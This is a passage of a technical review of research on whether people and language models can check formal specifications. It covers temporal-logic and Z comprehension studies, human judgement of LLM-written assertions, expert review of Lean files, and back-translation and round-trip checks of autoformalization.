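In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested the common belief that people can read a formal specification and tell how a robot or other autonomous system will behave. (STL is Signal Temporal Logic, the language of the robot command about regions A, B and C.) They first searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of those 25 cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none had tested its specifications on anyone except its own authors.

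For their own test, they recruited 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Participants learned the notation and the rules of a simple grid-based game of capture the flag, and answered practice questions with feedback. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move.

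Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, and there were three possible answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, with a further $25 for the highest score.

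An invented example shows why the task is difficult. Suppose blue starts at home and has 20 steps:

`F[0,20] Flag ∧ F[0,20] Home ∧ G[0,20] ¬Red`

Blue must be at the flag at some moment, be at home at some moment, and never be on a red agent's square. Walking to the flag and back satisfies this and wins. But blue is already at home at step 0, so a plan that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the formula too, and it doesn't win. A valid specification has to place the return after the capture:

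`F[0,10] (Flag ∧ F[0,10] Home) ∧ G[0,20] ¬Red`

A reader who stops after finding one winning plan will approve the first formula. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of their participants did something like this.

The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The second comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because spotting an invalid specification but choosing the wrong reason counted as an error. Still, they leaned towards approval. On valid specifications they were right much more often than wrong (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.82, which is large by convention). On specifications that allowed blue to lose, they were wrong much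 more often than right (d = −1.12).

Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, a version that replaced the symbols with English words and put each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. Siu and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between the formats, although participants said they preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. But individual scores varied so much that the study could have missed a modest benefit from one format. It could also have missed a modest effect of complexity. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, and the longer ones produced slightly, but not significantly, more errors.

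Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. The rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Only 13 participants counted as familiar, and their scores varied widely. These 13 were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was only very slightly higher for correct answers (d = 0.09), so the ratings would have been almost useless for deciding which specifications needed a second look.

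In a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the skill through active learning, in which people practise with the material instead of only reading about it. Mean accuracy was 65% (standard deviation 15 points), higher than in the first experiment. The teaching doesn't seem to be the reason, since participants with no active learning, with active learning, and with active learning plus feedback did not differ significantly.

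Neither experiment is quite a test of translation. A person who reviews a translation compares the formula with the English sentence beside it. Participants in the first experiment had to work out whether every plan that a formula allows would win a game, which requires searching through possible plans as well as understanding the formula. The task was new to them, and they had no solver or simulator. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues do not apply their percentages to professional work, and they add that experts seldom check specifications by hand in this way. However, the specifications were shorter than the rules for a real mobile robot usually are, and the opponents stood still.

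### How people misread a formula

People do better when they only have to explain what a short formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) became interested in this after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a talk and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. This logic has the operators F, G and U without time limits, plus X, which means "in the next state".

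Over two years, the study tested three groups of students from a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The 11 students in the last round explained their reasoning aloud.

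In the last two student rounds, the students got 23% and 24% of the translations from logic into English wrong, compared with 15% for the researchers. Both groups did worse at translating English into logic, where the students got 47% wrong in both rounds and the researchers 28%. Reading formulas was therefore easier than writing them, which is some support for having a model write the formula and a person review it.

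But a person can translate a formula into correct English and still misunderstand it. Someone who translates `Red U Green` as "red is on until green is on" has not shown that they know what the formula requires if green never comes on. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about sequences of states partly for this reason. The table shows some of the misreadings they found, each with a sequence on which the misreading and the formula give different results.

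| Formula | Common misreading | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| `Red → X X X Red` | Whenever red is on, it is on again three states later | Red is on only in the second state. The formula is true, because it concerns only what follows if red is on in the first state |
| `Red U Green` | Red stays on until green comes on, if green ever does | Red is on forever and green never comes on. The formula is false |
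| `Red U Green` | Red goes off when green comes on | Red is always on and green comes on in the third state. The formula is true |
| `G (Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red))` | Red blinks forever | Red never comes on. The formula is vacuously true |

Half of the 57 students misread "until" in the way shown in the second row, as did 9 of the 11 students in the last round and two of the researchers. Four of those 11 students and four researchers misread the first formula, even though each researcher saw only some of the questions. Ordinary English probably contributes to both errors. "If the light is red, it is red again three seconds later" sounds like a general rule, and in conversation, "wait here until I call" does not guarantee a call.

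Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences of states and found a weaker form of the bias they had seen in their own experiment. Correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones except in one set of answers about sequences that violated the formula. All the participants had some training in the logic, so training does not seem to remove the bias completely.

Studies of Z, an older specification language based on set theory, had similar results. Siu and colleagues summarise work from the 1990s by Vinter and colleagues, who tested computer scientists trained in Z. Participants often used the same shortcuts that people use with ordinary language, such as treating a case as relevant to a rule because it contained the same words, even when the rule did not apply to it. If the symbols referred to real things, participants relied on their knowledge of those things instead of the formula.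 Someone reviewing a translation can easily make the same mistake by taking a sensible name as evidence that the formula is sensible. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

A 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported more favourable results. Students in a course on specification and verification correctly interpreted Z symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations 63%. Siu and colleagues reply that these students were studying the subject at the time, and that their best result was for recognising symbols, which mostly requires memory. The students scored lower when they had to reason about what a specification implied, which is mostly what a reviewer does.

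### Python assertions written by language models

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in model-written Lean or temporal logic and counted how many of them readers found. The closest one used Python and errors the models had made themselves. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion here is a small specification that a computer can run: a line of code that checks a function's output and raises an error if the check fails.

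Kaufman and colleagues selected 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study. Each participant judged ten cases. In each case, the participant saw the function's English description, its code and one of the two assertions, and decided whether the assertion was correct, assuming the code was correct.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. However, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took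 longer on average (123 seconds) than those who accepted one (97 seconds).

The largest gap occurred with a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With `ret` for the output and `a` and `b` for the lists, the incorrect assertion amounts to this:

`ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])`

The last condition only counts how often a value appears in the output, so it does not remove repeats, although it looks as if it does. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1]. The expression on the right produces [1, 1], so the assertion rejects the correct output. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it.

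The bias towards approval holds on average but not for every function. On one about matching brackets, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well for missing conditions, and one participant quickly noticed that an assertion didn't require its inputs to be integers. It works less well when every condition seems to have a counterpart but one counterpart computes the wrong thing, as `ret.count(v) == 1` does. In CLEVER, Claude's mistakes were often missing requirements, so clause-by-clause comparison may suit the errors of newer models better than those of GPT-4, though nobody has tested this.

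Most cases also included an English comment describing the assertion. Comments did not improve accuracy, even when exact. People were less accurate when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was exact. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

In this experiment, an assertion counted as incorrect only if it rejected at least one correct output, which makes it incomplete in the terms used for Dai and colleagues' example. As with the CLEVER specifications, such errors are easier to find by other means than the errors in loose assertions, which accept wrong outputs. Participants only rated how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. The experiment therefore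 does not show how often people would approve an assertion that is too loose, although the weak correlation is not encouraging.

As with the model judges, the value of a reader's verdict depends on how common errors are. Half of the assertions here were incorrect. If only 10% were, and readers judged them with the same accuracy, an approval would raise the chance that an assertion is correct from 90% to about 93%, and only about 17% of rejected assertions would actually be incorrect. Readers who expected few errors would probably reject fewer assertions, so their accuracy rates would differ somewhat. Still, a reviewer who already knows the error rate learns little more from one reading at this level of accuracy.

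### Why a rating is not a test

User studies of tools that write specifications often don't measure whether people can find errors. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications with and without a tool, and the study measured how many tasks they completed, how long they took and how usable they found the tool.

In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students to judge finished specifications. Their tool, also called SpecSyn, uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. The students had taken courses on the specification language and its verifier. For each of 14 functions, they saw five specifications, one written by people and four by automatic tools, without knowing which was which. They gave each specification two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how much it helped them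 understand the program and one for how well it captured the program's intended function.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended function |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The last three rows do not differ significantly. AutoSpec, which tends to produce trivial conditions, received the lowest ratings, so the students could clearly tell an almost empty specification from a substantial one. But the study included no specifications with known errors and no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show whether a student would have noticed a wrong specification. If a specification looked thorough but had an error in one clause, a reader who found the error and a reader who missed it could both rate it 4.

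Other results from the same work suggest that the students' ratings did not reflect missing content. On the full benchmark, SpecSyn's specifications covered about 76% of the content of the human-written ones on average, but the students rated the two about equally. Coverage may have been better on the 14 functions, since every tool could handle them. The tools also worked from the code, so a specification could reproduce a fault in it. A student who inferred the program's purpose from the same code might then rate that specification highly.

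Measuring how well readers detect errors would require giving them correct specifications and ones with known errors, in a known proportion, and counting how many of each they accept. Kaufman and colleagues did this for Python. The same design would work for Lean, with either the model's real errors or errors that the experimenters insert.

### An expert review of 300 Lean problems

In the Python experiment, participants spent about two minutes on each case. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful review. Language models turned 3,037 programming exercises from the website LeetCode into Lean files, and one author with Lean experience reviewed 300 of them by hand.

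Each file has four parts. The precondition defines the valid inputs and the postcondition defines the correct outputs. An executable postcondition defines the same outputs in a form that Lean can run on test cases. The implementation is the program itself. The reviewer compared each part with the exercise's English description, using a fixed question for each, and did not consult a model or an automatic judge. An error counted only if the reviewer supplied a test case that exposed it, a written explanation, and a corrected file that compiled and passed the existing tests.

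| Part | What the reviewer checked | Problems with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Does it admit exactly the inputs that the description allows? | 3 |
| Postcondition | Does it include every condition on the answer? | 10 |
| Executable postcondition | Does it accept the same outputs as the postcondition? | 0 |
| Implementation | Does it give correct answers, always stop and run fast enough? | 10 |

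Of the 300 problems, 22 (7.3%) had an error, and one had errors in two parts. The review found 21 of the 22, and an attempt to prove the program correct revealed the other. All 300 files had already passed their tests and been approved by several model judges, so the review caught errors that these checks had missed. Easy exercises had errors slightly more often than hard ones (9.7% against 5.5%), although the numbers are small.

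This is good evidence that an expert can find real errors in model-written Lean. It is weaker evidence of how many an expert misses, because nobody knew the true number in advance. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tried to prove, for each problem, that the two versions of the postcondition agree. In a separate count, they list 14 specification errors in these 300 problems. The review alone found 9, the review and the proof attempts both found 3, and the proof attempts alone found 2, which the reviewer had passed. The reviewer therefore caught three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed. Five cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and proof attempts expose only certain kinds of error.

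One of the two missed errors was a matter of brackets. The postcondition had this form:

Written: `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`

Intended: `∀ i, i < n → (A ↔ B)`

As Lean reads it: `∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B`

The intended condition applies only to positions below n. As Lean parses the formula, the part in brackets is vacuously true for every i ≥ n, so B must hold for those i too. In this problem it could not, so the specification rejected every possible output. The formula looks right to anyone who groups the symbols by their intended meaning, as a careful reviewer with Lean experience did. People made the same kind of mistake when they wrote the CLEVER references.

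In the nine cases that only the review found, Wang, Yuan and colleagues had already proved that the two versions of the postcondition agreed on every valid input. The proofs missed these errors because both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise, and a person had to read the English to notice it.

The reviewer was an author of the work and had a stake in the dataset's quality, which could encourage either thoroughness or leniency. A second review was partly protected from this influence because its two readers did not know which of two models had written each specification or what the automatic checks had concluded. They examined 100 specifications that the checks had accepted and found errors in 10. All 10 allowed inputs that the exercise excludes, for example by omitting a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits.

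The two readers of the LeetCode specifications had 20 in common and agreed on all of them, including two with errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers disagreed on at least a quarter of the rejected translations. The specifications there were harder and had been selected because the judges had rejected them, so some difference is expected. The standard of evidence also differed. Reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* graded how closely two meanings matched, while the LeetCode readers supported each error with a specific input that the formula admitted and the exercise ruled out, which others can check.

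## Does translating the formula back into English help a reviewer?

Back-translation helps language models find faulty formulas, although the strongest models gain little from it. Nobody seems to have measured whether it helps people. English renderings did not make readers more accurate in the experiments described above, but those experiments were not designed to test back-translation.

A model first translates the original text into a formula. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, then describes the formula in English. Finally, a person or another model compares this description with the original text. Both texts are in English, so a person comparing them does not have to read logic.

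A reviewer should compare the original and the back-translation in both directions. Checking that each clause of the original appears in the back-translation reveals conditions the formula omits, and checking the reverse reveals conditions it adds. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) builds this two-way comparison into a system that translates English into program assertions.

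### One fault exposed and one hidden

The model that writes the back-translation must not see the original text. A faulty formula often looks very similar to the correct one, and a model that knows the intended meaning may describe that instead of what the formula actually means. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *claimcheck* that showing the model the original requirement lowered the share of faulty formulas their system caught by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The share of faithful formulas it accepted stayed the same or rose.

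One of their examples is a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A contract states what a piece of code may assume about its input (`requires`) and what must be true of its output (`ensures`). The requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result, `c`:

`requires a.Length > 0`

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, `a[0..k]` contains the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, position k. For the array [5, 6, 7], this contract therefore requires the output [5, 6], but the correct output is [6, 7]. The slice should have been `a[1..]`. A reader who expects a slice with one element missing could easily approve the contract. But the model that described the contract, which was not given the requirement, wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". This obviously conflicts with a requirement about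 the front element. The model was given the method's name, `remove_front`, which could have led to a wrong description but did not.

A fluent back-translation can also hide a fault. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a Lean example that amounts to the following. Let n be the least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

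The algebra is fine, but n does not exist. Zero counts as a natural number here, so every natural number is the sum of two natural numbers, itself and 0. The text therefore leaves r undefined. The Lean version defines n with `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty here, so n is 0 and r is 1 in the Lean version, and Lean accepts the proof.

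A model could describe this definition in two ways:

| Back-translation | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| n is the least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers | Matches the original, so the fault stays hidden |
| n is the least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers, or 0 if there is none | Differs from the original, so the fault is visible |

The shorter description is better English, and most mathematicians would read `sInf` that way. But it replaces the unusual meaning of the Lean definition with the ordinary meaning of "least", which is also what the original text meant. Hiding the original from the model does not prevent this, because the model can make the same substitution based on how people usually write. A translation back into English could also hide the bracket error that the expert reviewer missed in the LeetCode specifications, if the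 model grouped the symbols as the author intended instead of as Lean does.

### The claimcheck experiment

Amster and colleagues tested back-translation on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of an English requirement and a formal artefact. The artefacts are 362 Dafny contracts and 2,872 theorem statements from mathematics competitions (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq, another proof assistant). Each pair is labelled faithful or faulty based on execution, a proof or the benchmark that supplied the pair.

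They created most of the faulty pairs by introducing errors into correct ones, for example by negating a theorem, changing a number or turning "for all" into "there exists". A judge could score well on such pairs just by noticing that someone had edited the formula, without understanding it, so about a third of the pairs are controls, in which the formula has changed but its meaning has not. For example, P may become ¬¬P or True ∧ P. A verifier or proof assistant confirmed that each Dafny and Lean control was equivalent to the original. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs pass verification, so the verifier could not be used to detect their faults.

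The tool, also called claimcheck, uses two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the formula without access to the requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that description with the requirement, without access to the formula. The simplest alternative is a single call that gives Sonnet both the requirement and the formula and has it answer yes or no. Claimcheck's instructions also list harmless rewrites and common kinds of error, so Amster and colleagues ran a second version of the single call with the same list.

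The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected. A judge that gave the same answer every time would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
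| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 over the single call with the list. The smaller gain is the better measure of what back-translation contributes. Letting the judge see the formula as well made it worse, mainly because it then rejected more faithful formulas.

claimcheck still missed 5.5% of the faulty Dafny contracts and 11.6% of the faulty Lean statements. For Dafny this is an improvement on the single call with the list, which missed 7.7%. For Lean it is not, since the single call missed only 4.1%. claimcheck scored higher on Lean because it raised far fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that it rejected about 13% of the faithful Lean statements, while the single call rejected about 30%.

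Which of the two is more useful depends on what the reviewer does with the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Lean statements are faulty and that the same rates apply:

| | Single call with the list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements flagged | 96 | 88 |
| Faulty statements missed | 4 | 12 |
| Faithful statements flagged | about 265 | about 115 |

With claimcheck, a reviewer who rechecks every flagged statement reads about 200 statements instead of about 360, but three times as many faults get through. That trade-off may be acceptable for a library of exercises and unacceptable for medical device software.

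The gain also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, letting the judge see the formula as well as the back-translation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode off, scored 54.7 on Lean with a plain single call, barely better than giving the same answer every time, and 82.2 with back-translation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 92.2 and 95.6 with a single call and the list, and back-translation changed its score by no more than a point in any of the four languages. So back-translation mostly makes up for a weak judge. A person who can't read Lean is also a weak judge of it, so there is reason to expect back-translation to help them, but these results don't show that it does.

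The faults in this collection are also easier to spot than many real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements simply negate the correct statement, as do 83% in Rocq. Every text is short, too. Results on errors that models made themselves are less encouraging. Amster and colleagues cite *Mathesis* (2025), in which DeepSeek-V3 judged model-written Lean statements that people had labelled. Back-translation scored an F1 of 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85. F1 combines the accuracy of a judge's positive verdicts with the share of positive cases it finds. That experiment tested the kind of error that a reviewer actually meets, but it used an older model and had no controls, so it doesn't refute the newer result.

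### The full round trip

Comparing two English texts still requires judgement. Some systems therefore add another translation and let a solver make the comparison:

1. A model translates the original text into a formula.
2. A model translates this formula back into English.
3. A model translates the English back-translation into a new formula.
4. A solver determines whether the original and new formulas are equivalent.

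VERIMED, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this for the 64 haemodialysis requirements. All the formulas drew on a fixed set of 85 variables for machine states and measurements, because a solver can't usefully compare formulas that share no symbols. All 64 new formulas were equivalent to the originals.

For a second device, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 formulas (93.75%) were equivalent on the first attempt. The other nine became equivalent after one round of repair. Common causes of disagreement were mixed-up values for alarms and infusion modes, missing "else" branches, and missing constraints from tables.

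The solver comparison can detect small changes. In the same study, the solver distinguished 249 of 256 altered requirements (97.3%) from the originals. The alterations included changed limits and removed conditions. But this test used the unaltered formula as a reference, which someone reviewing a new translation doesn't have.

Legal texts are much harder. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's wildlife law. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated every rule. When the formulas disagreed, the same model looked for the earliest faulty translation, repaired it and redid the later ones, up to three times per rule.

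As an additional check, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. The study counts a rule as drifted if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drift among equivalent rules | Drift among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
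| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Drift was more common when the formulas disagreed, and Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that equivalence predicts faithfulness. But across all the repair methods they tried, about 16% of the rules with equivalent formulas had still drifted. The drift measure is noisy because it relies on a general-purpose language model that tends to give too much weight to the words two texts share.

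Both checks use the back-translation. Even if the original formula is perfect, a bad back-translation will probably make the new formula disagree with it, and will also differ from the text of the law. The link between equivalence and drift could therefore come largely from bad back-translations, so it is weak evidence of how often the original formula was wrong.

A failed round trip has the same problem, because the fault may lie in any of the three translations. Claude attributed the failure to the original formula in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules, and most often attributed it to the new formula. GPT attributed it to the original formula in 83% and 97% of its diagnoses, mostly because its instructions told it to examine that formula first. With neutral instructions, the figures for GPT's initial failures were 9% and 16%.

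For some rules, every attempted repair failed. One recurring cause was an exception that suspends a duty. The back-translation turned the exception into a positive statement, which gave the new formula the opposite meaning. In other cases the vocabulary had no symbol for something in the rule, and the two translations used different substitutes.

*ITPEval* (2026) ran round trips in four proof assistants and counted how often the formal texts at both ends passed the checker. This is a weaker test than comparing the formulas for equivalence, since two unrelated statements can both pass.

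### What a successful round trip shows

Only the first translation uses the original text. After that, the model works from the formula, and the solver compares the two formulas. If the last two translations are accurate, the second formula will match the first, no matter how badly the first represents the text.

For example, one of the haemodialysis requirements is to disconnect the dialyser and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C, and its altered version requires the opposite. If a model made this mistake when it wrote the formula, an accurate back-translation would describe the opposite requirement. An accurate translator would then turn that description into the same wrong formula, and the solver would find the two formulas equivalent. But a person who compared the back-translation with the original text would notice the mistake immediately.

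Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a translation that drops one of a rule's conditions. The condition is then also missing from the back-translation and the new formula, so the check passes. They describe this as an error that affects both translations in the same way, but only the original translation has to be wrong, because the next two steps will preserve the omission if they are accurate.

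An ambiguous sentence can also pass the round trip. VERIMED translated the requirements repeatedly and found that 12 of the 64 had more than one reading. If the round trip used the original wording, as seems likely, all 12 passed. One of them requires the temperature of the dialysis fluid to be "within 33 to 40°C", which leaves open whether exactly 33 °C and exactly 40 °C are allowed.

Suppose the original formula excludes 33 and includes 40. A precise back-translation would be "above 33 °C and at most 40 °C", which translates into the same formula again. This wording removes the ambiguity, although nobody has decided whether 33 °C is safe. A vaguer back-translation, such as "between 33 and 40 °C", keeps the ambiguity, so it produces the same formula only if the next translator happens to make the same choice.

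A successful round trip is therefore mainly evidence that the back-translation describes the formula accurately. In practice it may be slightly more informative, since requirements that are hard to translate in one direction are probably hard in the other, and failed round trips can help a reviewer find them. But the reviewer still needs to compare the original formula with the original text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* likewise cautions that a round trip does not always reliably show whether the forward translation was correct.

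### Who checks the back-translation?

Bastounis and colleagues, whose main example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, discuss translating a Lean proof into English to compare it with the original argument. They object that someone would then have to establish both that the English faithfully represents the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches that of the original, which they consider as hard as producing a faithful translation in the first place. The same objection applies to formulas, since a person who can't trust a model to translate English into logic has no obvious reason to trust one to translate logic into English.

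They also prove that no program can always determine whether a text like the one in their Lean example has a faithful translation. In that example, whether n exists depends on whether a particular equation always has a solution, and no program can settle such questions for every equation of this type. The result covers all possible texts and leaves open how well a check works on the texts that people actually write. A person can settle the question for the example's equation in one line.

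Back-translation cannot guarantee faithfulness, as the objection says, but it can still be useful because an error in the back-translation does not usually hide a fault. A bad back-translation causes a false alarm if the formula is correct, and will usually still differ from the original text if the formula is faulty. A fault stays hidden only when the back-translation omits it or happens to undo it. claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty Lean statements and 94.5% of the faulty Dafny contracts, although a small model wrote its back-translations and nobody had checked them. Amrollahi and colleagues similarly defend the full round trip as providing some reassurance without guaranteeing correctness.

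Models also seem to make fewer mistakes when translating back into English than when translating into formal logic. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean and shows the students an English description of the Lean version of each step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18.8%). Most of these errors arose in translating into Lean, three arose in both directions, and one arose only in translating back into English. The rate was much higher for incorrect steps because the system revised its Lean code until it compiled, which silently corrected some of the students' mistakes. An accurate English description gives students a chance to notice such corrections, though the experts' figures do not measure how often they did.

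The full round trip can answer part of the objection. A reviewer compares the back-translation with the original text, and the solver's verdict gives some reason to believe that the back-translation matches the formula. Another option is a program that puts formulas into English by fixed rules. People could check the rules once instead of checking every description, but the English would probably be stiff.

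Even the combination would probably miss the fault in the Lean example. "The least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers" matches the original text. Another model would very likely translate it into Lean using `sInf`, so the new definition would be equivalent to the old one. But if a reviewer asked which number n is, Lean's definition would give 0, which is the sum of 0 and 0.

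## Can examples and rival versions reveal what reading misses?

A concrete example can expose an error that a reader has missed, if at least one rival formula treats the example differently. Several tools therefore have a language model write more than one formula for the same text. A solver or test generator finds a situation where two of the formulas disagree, and the user decides what should happen. The tool then discards every formula that doesn't match the user's decision.

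*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes a case where an example exposed an error that back-translation missed. The English text requires that after an element is inserted at a valid position in a Java list, the element is at that position. Two candidate assertions differ only when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for "no object", because one compares elements in a way that fails on `null`. A model's English description of the faulty assertion matched the original text so well that a model judge gave it the highest possible score. But a single example with `null` distinguished the two candidates, and a program that simulated the user and knew the correct assertion chose the right one.

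### Four readings of one requirement

The requirement "Every request is followed by a grant" can be read in at least four ways. The table gives a formula for each, with r for a request and g for a grant. The last three columns show whether each formula holds for a run in which the only request comes in step 1 and the only grant comes in the step shown.

| Reading | Formula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
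|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same step | `G (r → g)` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Exactly one step later | `G (r → X g)` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| In the same step or any later one | `G (r → F g)` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| In any later step | `G (r → X F g)` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

To find a run that separates two formulas φ and ψ, a solver looks for one that makes exactly one of them true:

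`(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)`

If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent and there is nothing to ask.

Two questions are enough to single out one of the four formulas. The tool first asks whether a grant in step 1 is acceptable. If it is, only "in the same step" and "in the same step or any later one" remain, and asking about a grant in step 2 separates them. If it isn't, "exactly one step later" and "in any later step" remain, and asking about a grant in step 3 separates those. A tool that started with step 2 could need three questions, because three of the four formulas allow a grant then.

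The answers to k yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ formulas. Distinguishing four candidates therefore takes at least two questions in the worst case, and distinguishing a thousand takes at least ten. If each example eliminates only one candidate, narrowing a thousand candidates to one takes 999 questions.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a tool called ARTEMIS, which looks for simple distinguishing runs. The paper reports that, on five collections of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS achieved 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier methods and cut manual validation work by a factor of up to 10.83. The reduction in validation work measures effort, not how often a person would misjudge a run.

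The AI programming tool Kiro already offers a commercial version of this idea. Its *Requirements analysis* feature translates requirements into logic, uses a solver to look for ambiguities, contradictions and gaps, and turns each finding into a question with two possible answers. The user never sees the formulas and can also let a language model answer the questions. This makes review easy but limits it to problems that the tool has noticed.

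### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the speaker wants a grant in one of the two steps after the request, which none of the four formulas expresses. The speaker rejects a grant in step 1 and accepts one in step 3, so the tool chooses "in any later step", which would also allow a grant a thousand steps later.

With two questions for four candidates, each possible pair of answers leaves exactly one formula, so the answers can't reveal that all four are wrong. An extra question can reveal this if, for example, the tool also shows a grant in step 4. The speaker will reject it, which rules out the remaining formula and shows that the tool needs new candidates. Asking a few more questions than the minimum is therefore worthwhile.

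An error that all the candidates share is harder to find, because the tool looks for disagreements and a shared error produces none. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes this problem in a system where panels of language models, rather than a user, judge the distinguishing runs. If no run separates the candidates, the judges have nothing to reject and the checks pass vacuously.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) limits the damage from a bad set of candidates by considering how the formula will be used, since some uses don't require a perfect translation. A company that enforces a rule needs a sound formula, because one looser than the rule lets violations through. A customer who relies on the company's promise needs a complete formula, because one stricter than the promise assumes more than the promise guarantees.

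One of their examples is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Three of the candidate formulas, from strictest to loosest, are:

1. Every request uses mutual TLS, in which both sides identify themselves with certificates, and carries a signed payment token.
2. Every request uses mutual TLS.
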